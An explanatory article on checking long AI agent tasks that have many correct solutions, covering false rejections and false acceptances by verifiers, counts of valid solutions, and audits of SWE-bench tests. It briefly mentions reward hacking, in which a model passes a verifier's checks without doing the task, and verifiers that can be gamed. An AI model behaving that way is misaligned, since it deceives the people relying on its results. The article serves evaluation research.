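# Verifying long AI agent tasks that have many correct solutions

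## What it means to check an agent's finished work

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. A surrounding program executes the model's output as a command, a file edit or a web request, returns the result to the model as text, and repeats this until the model stops or the time runs out. Companies and research laboratories now give agents jobs that would take a skilled person days or weeks, such as porting a large program to another language, building a working copy of a chat service, or speeding up numerical code. When the agent stops, somebody has to decide whether it did the job.

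A person can check an agent's work by reading it, but this soon becomes impractical. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,300 runs of agents on long software tasks. The models wrote about 193 million tokens (word fragments) in those runs, or nearly 150,000 per run, roughly the length of a long novel. So another program, sometimes another language model, usually checks the work instead. The procedure that accepts, rejects or scores the work is called the verifier. A verifier is trivial to write for an exam question whose answer is a single number. It is harder to write for a job of many hours, because many different results may be correct, and the verifier has to pass all of them while failing results that only look correct.

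### One task from instruction to score

The 20 tasks in SWE-Marathon share a format typical of the field. Each begins with an instruction file that describes the outcome and leaves the method to the agent. The file may include acceptance criteria or refer to an outside standard, but it contains none of the cases the verifier will later use to test the result.

The agent works inside a container, an isolated computer system with its own files and programs, where it can install, break and delete things without harming anything outside. It reads files, runs commands, and writes and tries out code. Most of the tasks include some visible tests, which the agent can run any number of times. The time limit is two to ten hours, for work that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours.

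When the run ends, the contents of the container become the submission, which a hidden verifier scores. In SWE-Marathon, the final score depends only on the submitted state, so the agent gains or loses no points for its reasoning itself. An attempt is one complete run, from the instruction to the submitted result.

The specification is everything the task requires, whether the instruction states it or a competent reader would infer it. A reference answer is one known correct solution. A person wrote one for each SWE-Marathon task, and the agent has no access to it. Desai and colleagues use the reference answer partly to test the task itself. They admit a task only if its reference answer passes the verifier and an agent that does nothing fails.

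### The ledger task

Suppose a company asks an agent to build a ledger service, a server program that holds accounts and transfers money between them. The instruction lists four requests from client programs that the service must answer over the network: open an account with a starting balance, get an account's balance, transfer an amount from one account to another, and list an account's past transfers.

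Amounts are whole numbers of cents. A transfer larger than the sender's balance must fail and leave both accounts unchanged. Every transfer request carries an identifier, and if a client sends the same request twice, perhaps because the network dropped the first reply, the money must move only once. Many clients may send requests at the same time. After a crash and a restart, the service must still hold every transfer it had confirmed.

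The container has an empty project folder, the usual programming languages and an optional database. A few sample requests with their replies serve as visible tests. The agent has eight hours, and it submits the folder with a command that starts the service.

Part of the specification is not in the instruction. Nobody writes down that requesting a balance must not change it, but any engineer would call a service broken if a request did change the balance. The task is invented, but SWE-Marathon has a similar one, in which agents must build a payments service modelled on Stripe's, and the verifier runs 12 tests on it through Stripe's own client software.

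### Two uses of a verifier

The first use is measurement, in which an evaluator runs a model on a set of tasks and reports the share of attempts that pass. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, and no combination passed in more than 30% of its attempts.

The second use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores its attempts receive, without a worked solution to copy. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of how researchers build such training tasks, describes the process in standard notation. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, which changes the state of the container from *s<sub>t</sub>* to *s<sub>t+1</sub>*. After the last step, *T*, the verifier returns a reward *r = R(s<sub>T</sub>)*, a number between 0 and 1. The training procedure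 then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable, which over many thousands of attempts gradually shifts the model's behaviour towards whatever the verifier rewards.

Reinforcement learning differs from the older method of training a model to imitate recorded solutions, each of which shows one path through the task. In reinforcement learning, the model finds its own path, and its result does not have to resemble earlier work to be rewarded unless the verifier checks for that. This freedom also allows reward hacking, in which the model passes the verifier's checks without doing the task as intended.

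### The valid set and the accepted set

We can state exactly what a verifier gets wrong by comparing two sets. The valid set, *S*, contains every result that satisfies the specification, and the accepted set, *A*, contains every result that the verifier passes. If the verifier gives a score instead of a verdict, *A* contains the results that score above the threshold for success. A verifier is perfect if *A = S*.

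A false rejection is a valid result that the verifier fails (in *S* but not in *A*). A false acceptance is an invalid result that the verifier passes (in *A* but not in *S*). The same verifier can be too harsh on some results and too lenient on others, so one scale from harsh to lenient can't describe its errors.

A verifier for the ledger task might look for a table named "accounts" in the service's database, then send fifty transfers one after another and compare the final balances with the correct ones. This verifier would fail a sound service that keeps its balances in a table named "wallets", although the instruction never mentions table names. It would also pass a service that loses money whenever two transfers arrive at the same instant, because it never sends two at once. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with invented counts for 100 attempts.

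| | The verifier passes the result (in *A*) | The verifier fails the result (outside *A*) |
|---|---|---|
| The result satisfies the specification (in *S*) | Correct pass: 28 | False rejection: 12, such as the sound service with a "wallets" table |
| The result violates the specification (outside *S*) | False acceptance: 12, such as the service that loses money under simultaneous transfers | Correct fail: 48 |

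The counts are chosen to make a point about measurement. Forty of the hundred results are valid, and the verifier passes forty, so the reported pass rate is exactly right although 24 of the verdicts are wrong. In general, if *v* is the share of attempts that are valid, *m* the share of valid attempts that the verifier fails, and *w* the share of invalid attempts that it passes, then

pass rate = *v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*w*.

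Here *v* is 0.4, *m* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.2, and the two errors cancel. A believable pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is sound. The errors don't cancel in training, because the model receives a low reward for twelve pieces of correct work and a high reward for twelve pieces of incorrect work, and both train it in the wrong direction.

False rejections can also remove a task from training. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes a common filter. In the version used by the task generator Endless Terminals, a strong model tries each new task 16 times, and the task is kept only if at least one try succeeds. This removes about half of the tasks that reach the filter. Some of those are surely impossible or broken, but the filter can't distinguish them from a good task whose verifier accepts only one way of solving it and so rejects all 16 tries.

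Adding checks is not enough either. If a result must pass every check, a new check can shrink *A* but never enlarge it. It may remove false acceptances, but it cannot correct false rejections and may create new ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the ledger verifier's author has to drop the required table name and add a test of simultaneous transfers.

Desai and colleagues require every task to meet something close to *A = S*, which they call specificity. The instruction and the verifier must agree on which final states are acceptable. They also require that the reference answer pass and the idle agent fail, which is much easier to test because it involves only two final states, one inside *A* and one outside. To learn about the rest, they run a few strong agents on each candidate task, typically three times, and read the logs to separate the agent's failures from faults in the task, such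 as ambiguous instructions or an unreliable verifier. They also have another agent search for ways to pass without doing the work. These checks are sensible, but they cover only a sample of final states, since nobody can list *S* for a task like the ledger.

### Kinds of check, from strictest to loosest

The strictest check accepts only text identical to the reference answer, so *A* has one member. This suits a task whose valid set also has about one member. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* gives the example of an agent that handles a customer's return. The verifier can compare the shop's database with the state that a correct refund would leave, and also check how the agent dealt with the customer. The same method would reject every submission of the ledger's source code except a copy of the reference.

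Tests written for one solution are somewhat looser. Their author has a particular program in mind, so the tests call its functions by name or require its exact error messages. A submission may differ from that program in anything the tests don't check, but it must match in everything they do, even if the instruction gave the agent no way to know the required names or messages.

A third kind of check, called a parity test, tests whether the agent's program behaves the same as another program. The verifier gives both programs the same input and compares their outputs, ignoring how either program works inside. In one SWE-Marathon task, the agent must write a C compiler, and the verifier compares it with gcc, a long-established C compiler, in 896 tests.

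The verifier can also check properties, without using a second program. A property is a statement that must be true of every valid result, on every permitted input. For the ledger, one property is that a refused transfer leaves both balances unchanged. The verifier can check this from the balances before and after, without a model answer. Similarly, in a SWE-Marathon task on matching protein networks, the verifier computes a quality score for whatever matching the agent found and passes it if the score clears a threshold.

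A judge's opinion is the loosest kind of check. A person, or more often a language model, decides whether the result is good enough, usually using a list of criteria. SWE-Marathon adds a judge for four of its cloned products, an agent that operates the product's screens as a user would. The final reward is the lower of the judge's score and the score from the ordinary tests, so a high score from the judge cannot make up for failed tests. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* calls checks by execution "cheap, objective, and hard to game", and describes opinion-based checks as easier to write but also easier to exploit. The claim about opinion-based checks is plausible. Whether checks by execution fit their description depends heavily on what they examine, as the ledger verifier with its fifty orderly transfers illustrates.

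The order describes how much freedom each kind of check normally leaves the agent, but individual checks can be exceptions. In another SWE-Marathon task, the agent must write a new version of a program that draws network diagrams, and about 560 tests require the output to match byte for byte. These tests compare behaviour, but they leave the agent less freedom than many tests written around one solution.

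### How long the tasks now are

The usual measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and expresses difficulty in human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human completion time of the software tasks that the model solves with a probability of one half. A model with a five-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, however long the model itself works.

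In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks for this measure. The longest horizon early that year was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, that forecast already looked much too low to her.

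She also advises against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contains few very long tasks, the human times for those are more often guesses than measurements, and the best models now solve nearly everything in it. The underlying difficulty is that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Fithian, who recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models, adds that multiplying the human time by the same factor does not always make a task harder for a model by the same amount, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

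METR does not test every model, and it warns in its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may delay or prevent a measurement. METR revised the measure again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision adds more open-ended work and tasks far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The 12-hour figure from March is therefore probably out of date as well as imprecise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write in the title of METR's own account of the new results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

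Figures from everyday research work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the shares were 23% and 13%. The gap between the two measures is partly due to their different tasks and ways of judging success. It is probably also because reinforcement learning has brought its largest gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Much of a research laboratory's work can't be checked this way.

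## Why longer tasks have more correct solutions

The instruction for the ledger service would fit on one page, but an agent that follows it has to make dozens of decisions the page does not mention, such as how to store the balances, how to divide the code into files, and what a client receives when a transfer fails. Usually several choices would satisfy the specification. Longer tasks tend to contain more such decisions, and each one multiplies the number of correct solutions.

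### Counting the combinations

The table lists seven decisions in the ledger task, each with three options that an engineer could defend. It applies if the sample replies show neither a failed transfer nor a list of past transfers, since a sample of either would settle its format.

| Decision | Three acceptable options | What the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A database server; a database in a single file; a log that the service rereads when it starts | The code |
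| Schema | A stored balance for each account; a balance computed from past transfers; both | The code |
| Simultaneous transfers | Locks on the two accounts; database transactions; one queue for all transfers | The code |
| Module boundaries | One file; one file per kind of request; separate layers for network, rules and storage | The code |
| Error format | A status code alone; a code with a sentence of text; a code with structured data | The replies that clients receive |
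| List of past transfers | Oldest first; newest first; sorted by identifier | The replies that clients receive |
| Order of work | Storage first; network requests first; tests first | Nothing in the submission |

The first two decisions allow 3 × 3 = 9 acceptable combinations, and the third raises the number to 27. In general, *k* independent decisions with *b* acceptable options each allow

*N* = *b<sup>k</sup>*

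combinations. If every combination leads to a different result, *N* is also the size of the valid set. The seven decisions in the table give 2,187 combinations, and 40 decisions with three options each give about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>. A computer that listed a million of them per second would need about 385,000 years.

The formula assumes that all decisions have the same number of acceptable options. If the numbers differ, *N* is their product, *N* = *b*<sub>1</sub> × *b*<sub>2</sub> × … × *b<sub>k</sub>*, and a decision with only one acceptable option contributes a factor of 1. The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, meaning that an acceptable option stays acceptable whatever the agent chooses elsewhere. This is often false, and the consequences depend on how the decisions are connected.

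The formula also doesn't include task length. To apply it to long tasks, we have to assume that they contain more open decisions than short ones. If a task twice as long contains twice as many, doubling the length squares the number of combinations, and 80 decisions give about 1.5 × 10<sup>38</sup>. But an eight-hour job of copying records from one form to another contains almost no open decisions, so it has few correct solutions however long it lasts.

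*k* also has no single true value. Storage could count as one decision, or as separate choices of database, file layout and when to write data to disk. So *b<sup>k</sup>* is a model that explains the growth, and 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> is not a measurement of the ledger task or any other.

### Two competent builders rarely agree on everything

Convention influences how programmers choose among acceptable options. Many would put a ledger in a database without much thought, for example, and a verifier's author might hope that such conventions lead competent builders to write nearly the same program.

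If two builders have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of 40 independent decisions, they agree on all 40 with a probability of 0.8<sup>40</sup>, or about once in 7,500 cases. Even 80% agreement requires a strong convention. When a decision has two options, about 89% of builders must prefer the same one for two random builders to agree that often. To agree on all 40 decisions half the time, they would need about a 98.3% chance of agreeing on each one.

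If a reference answer uses the popular option for every decision, a builder is somewhat more likely to match it than to match a random second builder. But a builder who takes the popular option 89% of the time matches the reference on all 40 decisions in only a little under 1% of cases, so matching the reference is still useless as a test of whether the work is correct.

Researchers have directly measured agreement on one kind of decision, the choice of names. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) described short programming situations to 234 students and professionals and asked them to name the variables and functions they would need. Some participants read the descriptions in Hebrew so that English words in the text would not steer their choice. The chance that two participants chose the same name is Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, where *p<sub>i</sub>*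 is the share who chose name *i*. The median over 47 naming questions was 6.9%.

Later experiments found similar medians of 6.0% (*Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, 2024) and 4.9% (*Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research*, 2021). Most developers in the original experiment understood the names others chose, so the varied names were not mistakes. But naming is an unusually free choice, and the participants had no existing code to imitate. Builders probably agree much more often on whether to use a database, so using 7% for all 40 decisions would be a poor guess.

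### The valid share shrinks

Most decisions also have options that violate the specification. A ledger that keeps balances only in memory loses them in a crash, and one that saves them once a minute loses transfers it has already confirmed. Suppose each decision has 10 options, of which 3 are acceptable. For 40 decisions, there are 10<sup>40</sup> combinations, and the fraction that are valid is (3/10)<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>−21</sup>. The table shows how these numbers change as the number of decisions increases.

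| Independent decisions | Valid combinations (3 acceptable options each) | Valid share (3 of 10 options acceptable) | Chance that two builders agree throughout (0.8 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30% | 80% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.24% | 33% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.0006% | 11% |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 3.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 1.2% |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 0.013% |

The verifier has to accept an enormous number of different results, but these are a tiny fraction of what an agent could submit, so the large number of correct answers doesn't justify accepting almost anything.

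A capable agent can still succeed despite this tiny share, because it rarely picks a bad option. If it picks an acceptable option 98% of the time, it gets all 40 decisions right in about 45% of its attempts. But if it has no preference among the acceptable options, each correct result has only a 1 in 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> chance of matching the reference answer.

### Routes, texts and behaviours

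People who say that a task has many solutions may be counting routes, texts or behaviours. A route is the sequence of actions an agent takes from the instruction to the submission. A text is the content of the submitted files. A behaviour is everything someone can observe from outside the program by running it.

Suppose 10 of the 40 ledger decisions affect only the route, as the order of work does, 24 change the code but nothing a client can observe, and 6 change the replies. If each decision has three acceptable options, there are 3<sup>40</sup> (about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>) combinations that differ in route, code or behaviour. These produce only 3<sup>30</sup> (about 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup>) distinct versions of the code and 3<sup>6</sup> (729) distinct behaviours.

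A verifier that checks only the final state, like those of Desai and colleagues, doesn't have to handle the variety of routes. If it checks only the service's replies, it doesn't have to handle the variety of texts either. It still has to handle the 729 behaviours, because the instruction leaves the error format and similar details open. A verifier that accepts only one of the three error formats fails 486 of them, even though it never examines the code.

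Agents seem to vary more in the steps they take than in the text they produce. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compares repeated attempts by coding agents with different sets of tools. With most combinations of model and tools, the attempts ended in similar patches (sets of code changes) even when the agents had read different parts of the project. This evidence comes from the same model repeating a task, so different builders may diverge more.

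Small programs are the easiest place to see that different code can produce the same behaviour. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), researchers randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code that the tests reached in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed all their tests. Weak tests could explain some of this, but the average was still 26.7% for four sorting programs whose tests ran every statement. In another experiment, the researchers accumulated edits in a sorting program of fewer than 200 machine-level instructions, discarding any edit that broke a test. They still had passing versions after 250 edits.

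To check whether passing programs were correct, the researchers read 35 edited versions of a bubble sort, a simple sorting algorithm. All 35 satisfied the specification. Of these, 21 had the same output and return value as the original, including some that repeated a computation. Another 12 printed different spaces or line breaks, and 2 returned a different value on exit. The specification allowed these differences because it required sorted numbers separated by whitespace but didn't fix the amount of whitespace or the return value.

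Correct programs can also differ on inputs outside the specification. The same paper gives two functions that return the smallest of three numbers. One compares the numbers directly, and the other sorts the list and returns the first entry. They agree on every list of three but can disagree on a list of four, where the first function ignores the last number. Both are correct because the specification covers only lists of three.

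A large program can be written in many different ways even when its behaviour is fixed. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave agents a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and asked them to write a program that behaves the same. The agents could choose any programming language and any structure. In 1,800 runs, covering nine models and 200 programs, they chose the language of the original exactly half the time.

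Yang and colleagues then compared the code from the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests with the human-written originals. The agents' programs had a median of 1,173 lines in 3 files, and the originals had 3,068 lines in 15 files. No run passed every test for its program, so missing features may explain part of the difference in length. The comparison shows how differently builders approach the same required behaviour, but not how many correct solutions exist.

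### Counts of distinct correct programs

Such counts exist for short tasks. In *Syntactic and Functional Variability of a Million Code Submissions*, Huang, Piech and colleagues analysed 1,008,764 student submissions to 42 programming problems from an online machine learning course that Stanford University offered in 2011. They converted the submissions, which averaged 16 lines, into syntax trees, which represent the code's structure and ignore its layout. They found over half a million different trees.

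That total includes wrong submissions, so it overstates the number of correct programs. The variety is clearer in the problem on fitting a straight line by gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps. For this problem, 28,605 submissions passed every test and so produced the same test output. A teacher's comments on its 30 most common syntax trees would have covered fewer than 16% of the students. Comments on the 50 most common test outputs would have covered at least 90% of students for almost every problem.

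Many of the trees differed only slightly, though. When Huang and colleagues linked trees that were within five small edits of each other, they found a more manageable number of common solutions. There are therefore fewer different ideas than different texts, which matters for teaching but not for verifying solutions by comparing their texts.

A more recent count, in *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers bug fixes in real software. The researchers used SWE-bench and SWE-bench-Live, two collections of bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each report comes with the developer's patch and with tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. The researchers kept 339 bugs whose tests were suitable for measuring speed, and had Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max write patches. They then removed comments and formatting and counted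 the different patches that passed the tests, including the developer's.

At least two different patches passed for 262 of the 339 faults, or 77%. For 38 faults, or 11%, all four models passed with patches that differed from one another and from the developer's. The study could find at most five different patches per fault, four from the models and one from the developer, so it gives a lower limit on the variety. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a patch is valid, and the comparison treats two patches as different even if one only moves the same code into a separate function. But many of the differences were substantial. In 42% of the 262 cases, the patches differed in how many machine instructions they executed by more than chance could explain.

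For example, five patches fixed the same bug in astropy, an astronomy library, in three different ways. A function that compares version numbers crashed when comparing "0.12dev" with "0.12.2". The developer's and DeepSeek's patches cut the version down to its leading numbers before comparing. GPT's and Qwen's switched to a heavier library that can read such versions, and Claude's used that library only if the lighter one failed. All five patches passed, but in the same benchmark the first method executed 48.8 billion instructions, the second 103.4 billion and the third 64.9 billion.

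The developers had removed the heavier library because it made astropy slower to load. The patches by GPT, Qwen and Claude are invalid if the specification includes keeping it out, but all three methods are valid if the specification covers only the comparison of versions. Even for a repair of a few lines, the number of correct solutions depends on which unwritten requirements one reads into the task.

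Peng and colleagues also report that, on faults both had solved, two sources wrote the same patch in 16% to 56% of cases, depending on the pair and the collection. If two sources agreed on each independent decision with a probability of 0.8, a rate of 56% would correspond to fewer than three decisions and 16% to about eight. One would expect such small numbers of decisions for single repairs.

GPT matched the developer's patch on 40% of the SWE-bench faults it solved. If a longer task consisted of ten independent repairs of that kind, ten correct patches would all match the developer's about once in 9,500 attempts. This is close to the result of the invented example with 40 decisions, but it starts from an observed rate. It still assumes that the repairs are independent.

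Agreement with the developer may even be inflated. Claude matched the developer on 48% of the faults it solved in SWE-bench, but on only 26% in SWE-bench-Live, whose tasks are newer. Peng and colleagues suggest that the newer faults are harder and less often have a simple, direct repair. Another possible explanation is that Claude saw some of the older patches, which are public, during training. Qwen's rate rose from 40% to 56%, however, so neither explanation fits every model.

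### Decisions that constrain each other

Real decisions often depend on earlier ones. If the ledger keeps its data in a plain log file, for example, it can't use database transactions to protect simultaneous transfers. The possible solutions therefore form a tree, where each choice determines which options remain. We can count them by multiplying the number of options left at each decision, unless that number differs between branches, in which case we count each branch separately and add the results.

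If earlier choices completely settle 20 of the 40 decisions, 3<sup>20</sup> or about 3.5 billion combinations remain. In the extreme case, the first decision settles all the others and the task has three correct results, whatever its length. The number of correct results grows exponentially with length only if longer tasks keep adding decisions that earlier choices leave partly open. A large software project surely adds such decisions, but the rate is unknown.

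Changes that don't solve a task individually can also solve it in combination. In *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space* (2018), Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues searched for repairs by applying random edits that left a program's tested behaviour intact. Interactions between edits produced 4.63% of the repairs across all the programs and 9% in a program called look. Counting solutions by testing each edit separately would miss these repairs.

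Dependence between decisions also makes agreement more likely. Two builders who pick the same web framework (a ready-made base for network services) inherit its folder layout and error format, among other things, so they agree on many later decisions. The figure of one in 7,500 is therefore too low. If one shared choice settled everything, two builders would agree on the whole program 80% of the time. Even so, comparing programs with a reference answer works only if nearly everybody makes the same early choice. A builder who picks another framework will differ from the reference almost everywhere, but their program may be just as correct.

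### Long tasks that still have one answer

Some long tasks have only one correct result. An agent might spend days counting the primes below a very large bound. It can do this in many ways, but if it submits only the number, comparing that number with a reference answer is the right check. This requires a question that fully determines the answer. Many data analysis questions do not, and teams with the same dataset can defend different numbers. If the agent must also submit a reusable program, many different programs would be correct.

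Several solutions to an optimisation task may share the best score. One task by Desai and colleagues asks for a small program that runs on an invented processor in fewer than 1,250 cycles, the processor's basic time steps. Any program that computes the right values within this limit is valid. A stricter limit leaves fewer valid programs, but several may tie even at the lowest possible number of cycles, for instance because two instructions can be swapped without affecting the timing. The verifier can measure each program's score without knowing any of the programs in advance.

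An adequate solution can be far worse than the best one. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, Li, Vaezipoor and colleagues (2022) designed robotics tasks that have many different high-level solutions but require planning thousands of steps ahead for the best performance. The standard training methods they tried often neglected distant consequences. Such tasks have many correct solutions if any working solution counts, but may have very few if only the best score does.

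A published standard can specify what a program must do without specifying its code. In another task by Desai and colleagues, the agent writes a decompressor in C for Zstandard, a widely used format for compressed files. A valid compressed file decompresses to exactly one sequence of bytes, so the verifier can compare the decompressor's output with the expected bytes in 43 tests. The agent can still choose its own functions, data structures and names.

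Different compressors can encode the same file in different ways, and one that spends more time searching for repetitions may produce a smaller result. All of these compressed files are valid if they expand to the original bytes. Comparing them with one reference file would fail most of them, while decompressing each one and comparing the result with the original would pass them all.

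## How comparison with a reference answer rejects correct work

The best-known benchmarks for software agents run tests on an agent's code rather than comparing it line by line with a developer's. But developers wrote most of those tests to confirm one particular patch, and some depend on details of that patch that aren't in the task description. An agent that makes a different but equally good choice about those details fails, much as it would if the verifier had compared its code with the patch.

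### How a bug report becomes a task

On sites such as GitHub, users of open-source projects report bugs and request features in public posts called issues. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. *SWE-bench* (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects. It kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Further filtering left 2,294 tasks.

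In each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It sees neither the tests nor the developer's patch, which serves as the reference answer. The verifier applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the developer's patch, so it should show whether the agent has fixed the bug. The second group passes both before and after the developer's patch, so a failure there suggests that the agent has broken something else. The agent's patch must pass every test in both groups.

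*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes a check in which a pull request qualifies only if at least one test fails before the merge and passes after it. But *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check runs the tests on only two versions of the program. SWE-Marathon's check, which uses the reference answer and an idle agent, has the same limit.

A correct patch that differs from the reference may fail because the developer wrote the tests with the finished reference patch at hand. Suppose the developer of a reference ledger service put the transfer logic in a function named `move_funds` and wrote a test that calls it directly. If an agent builds a service that answers every client correctly but names its function `transfer`, the test stops with an error because `move_funds` doesn't exist.

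In the naming experiments by Feitelson and colleagues, the median probability that two participants chose the same name was 6.9%. At that rate, about one correct ledger in 14 would pass a test that requires one unmentioned name, and about one in 210 would pass if the test required two. The real odds are probably better because programmers who extend existing code can follow its conventions, but tests for a longer task can depend on more names.

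### Correct fixes that fail

pylint is a program that checks Python code for mistakes. It includes a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the issue behind the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The user would like the diagrams to show these types. The developer's patch added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. The issue doesn't mention it.

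OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a diagram task whose test file imports a function by name. If an agent solves the problem without defining a function of that name, Python stops with an import error while loading the file. None of the tests in it run, so the agent's diagrams go unchecked even though they may be exactly what the user wanted.

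The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, a function in the mathematics library sympy that looks for numbers *x* such that *x<sup>n</sup>* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses a root when *p* divides *a*. For example, 17 × 17 is divisible by 17, so 0 is a root of *x*<sup>5</sup> = 17 × 17 mod 17, but the function doesn't return it.

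The developer's pull request fixed this fault and two others, and extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. The benchmark took the task's text from only one of the three issues, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often implemented the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. Those tests are reasonable for the pull request, since they check behaviour that a user could observe, but they are unfair for this task because no competent reader would infer the other two fixes from its text.

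A test can also require one value where the issue allows several. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A form field for dates crashed when a request contained a very large year, month or day, and the issue requires only that the crash be fixed. The test requires the field to return exactly the text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

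### How common these tests are

OpenAI tried to remove SWE-bench tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a more reliable subset of 500.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they found. They concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the task didn't describe, as in the sympy task. The remaining 5.1% with serious faults had other kinds.

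The 59.4% applies only to the sample of 138 hard tasks. A test that rejects correct fixes makes a task look hard, so such tests will be unusually common in a sample of hard tasks. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the 500 tasks in the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because o3 may consistently solve a task with an overly strict test if it happens to make the choice the test accepts.

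Aggarwal and Hu estimated the share for the whole benchmark. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the text and tests of each task, but not the original fix or the rest of the project. They asked each model to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task, but have not seen the tests or the original fix. The model then judged whether every reasonable correct fix by these developers would pass the tests. They flagged a task only if both models thought some of these fixes would fail.

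In a test on 206 tasks that earlier human reviews and agents' results had marked as either overly strict or sound, the models flagged 89% of the strict tasks and 4% of the sound ones. In the full benchmark, they flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading agents had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved. This is what one would expect if OpenAI's sample of hard tasks overstated the general rate.

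Aggarwal and Hu checked the flags by running code. They had Claude loosen any requirement in the flagged tests that the task did not specify, then reran 2,186 patches that had originally failed only the tests of the fix itself. Of these, 61% now passed. But loosening a test can let more patches pass even if the original test was fair. When Claude loosened tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and many of those the researchers inspected had missed a case that the original test rightly covered. So at most 61% of the 2,186 patches were wrongly rejected. If all the patches that passed in the first rerun were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks, and 28 agents would change rank.

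A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, has longer tasks. They may take a professional hours or days, and their reference patches average 107 lines across four files (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation that July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks in detail, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each of the 286 tasks, and 249 were judged broken.

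Some of these tasks are broken in other ways, such as having tests that accept incomplete work or instructions that mislead the agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task in which an agent that follows the instruction fails, because the instruction calls for one space and the hidden test expects two.

| Audit | Tasks examined | Tasks found faulty | Kinds of fault counted |
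|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | 82 (59.4% of the 138) | Strict tests, unstated demands and some others |
| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Verified | All 500 | 117 (23%) | Strict tests and unstated demands |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro, review with AI agents | 286 flagged by a filter | 200 (27.4% of all 731) | All kinds, including lenient tests |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro, review by engineers | The same 286 | 249 (34.1% of all 731) | All kinds, including lenient tests |
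| Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-bench Pro | All 731 | 258 (35%) | Strict tests and unstated demands |

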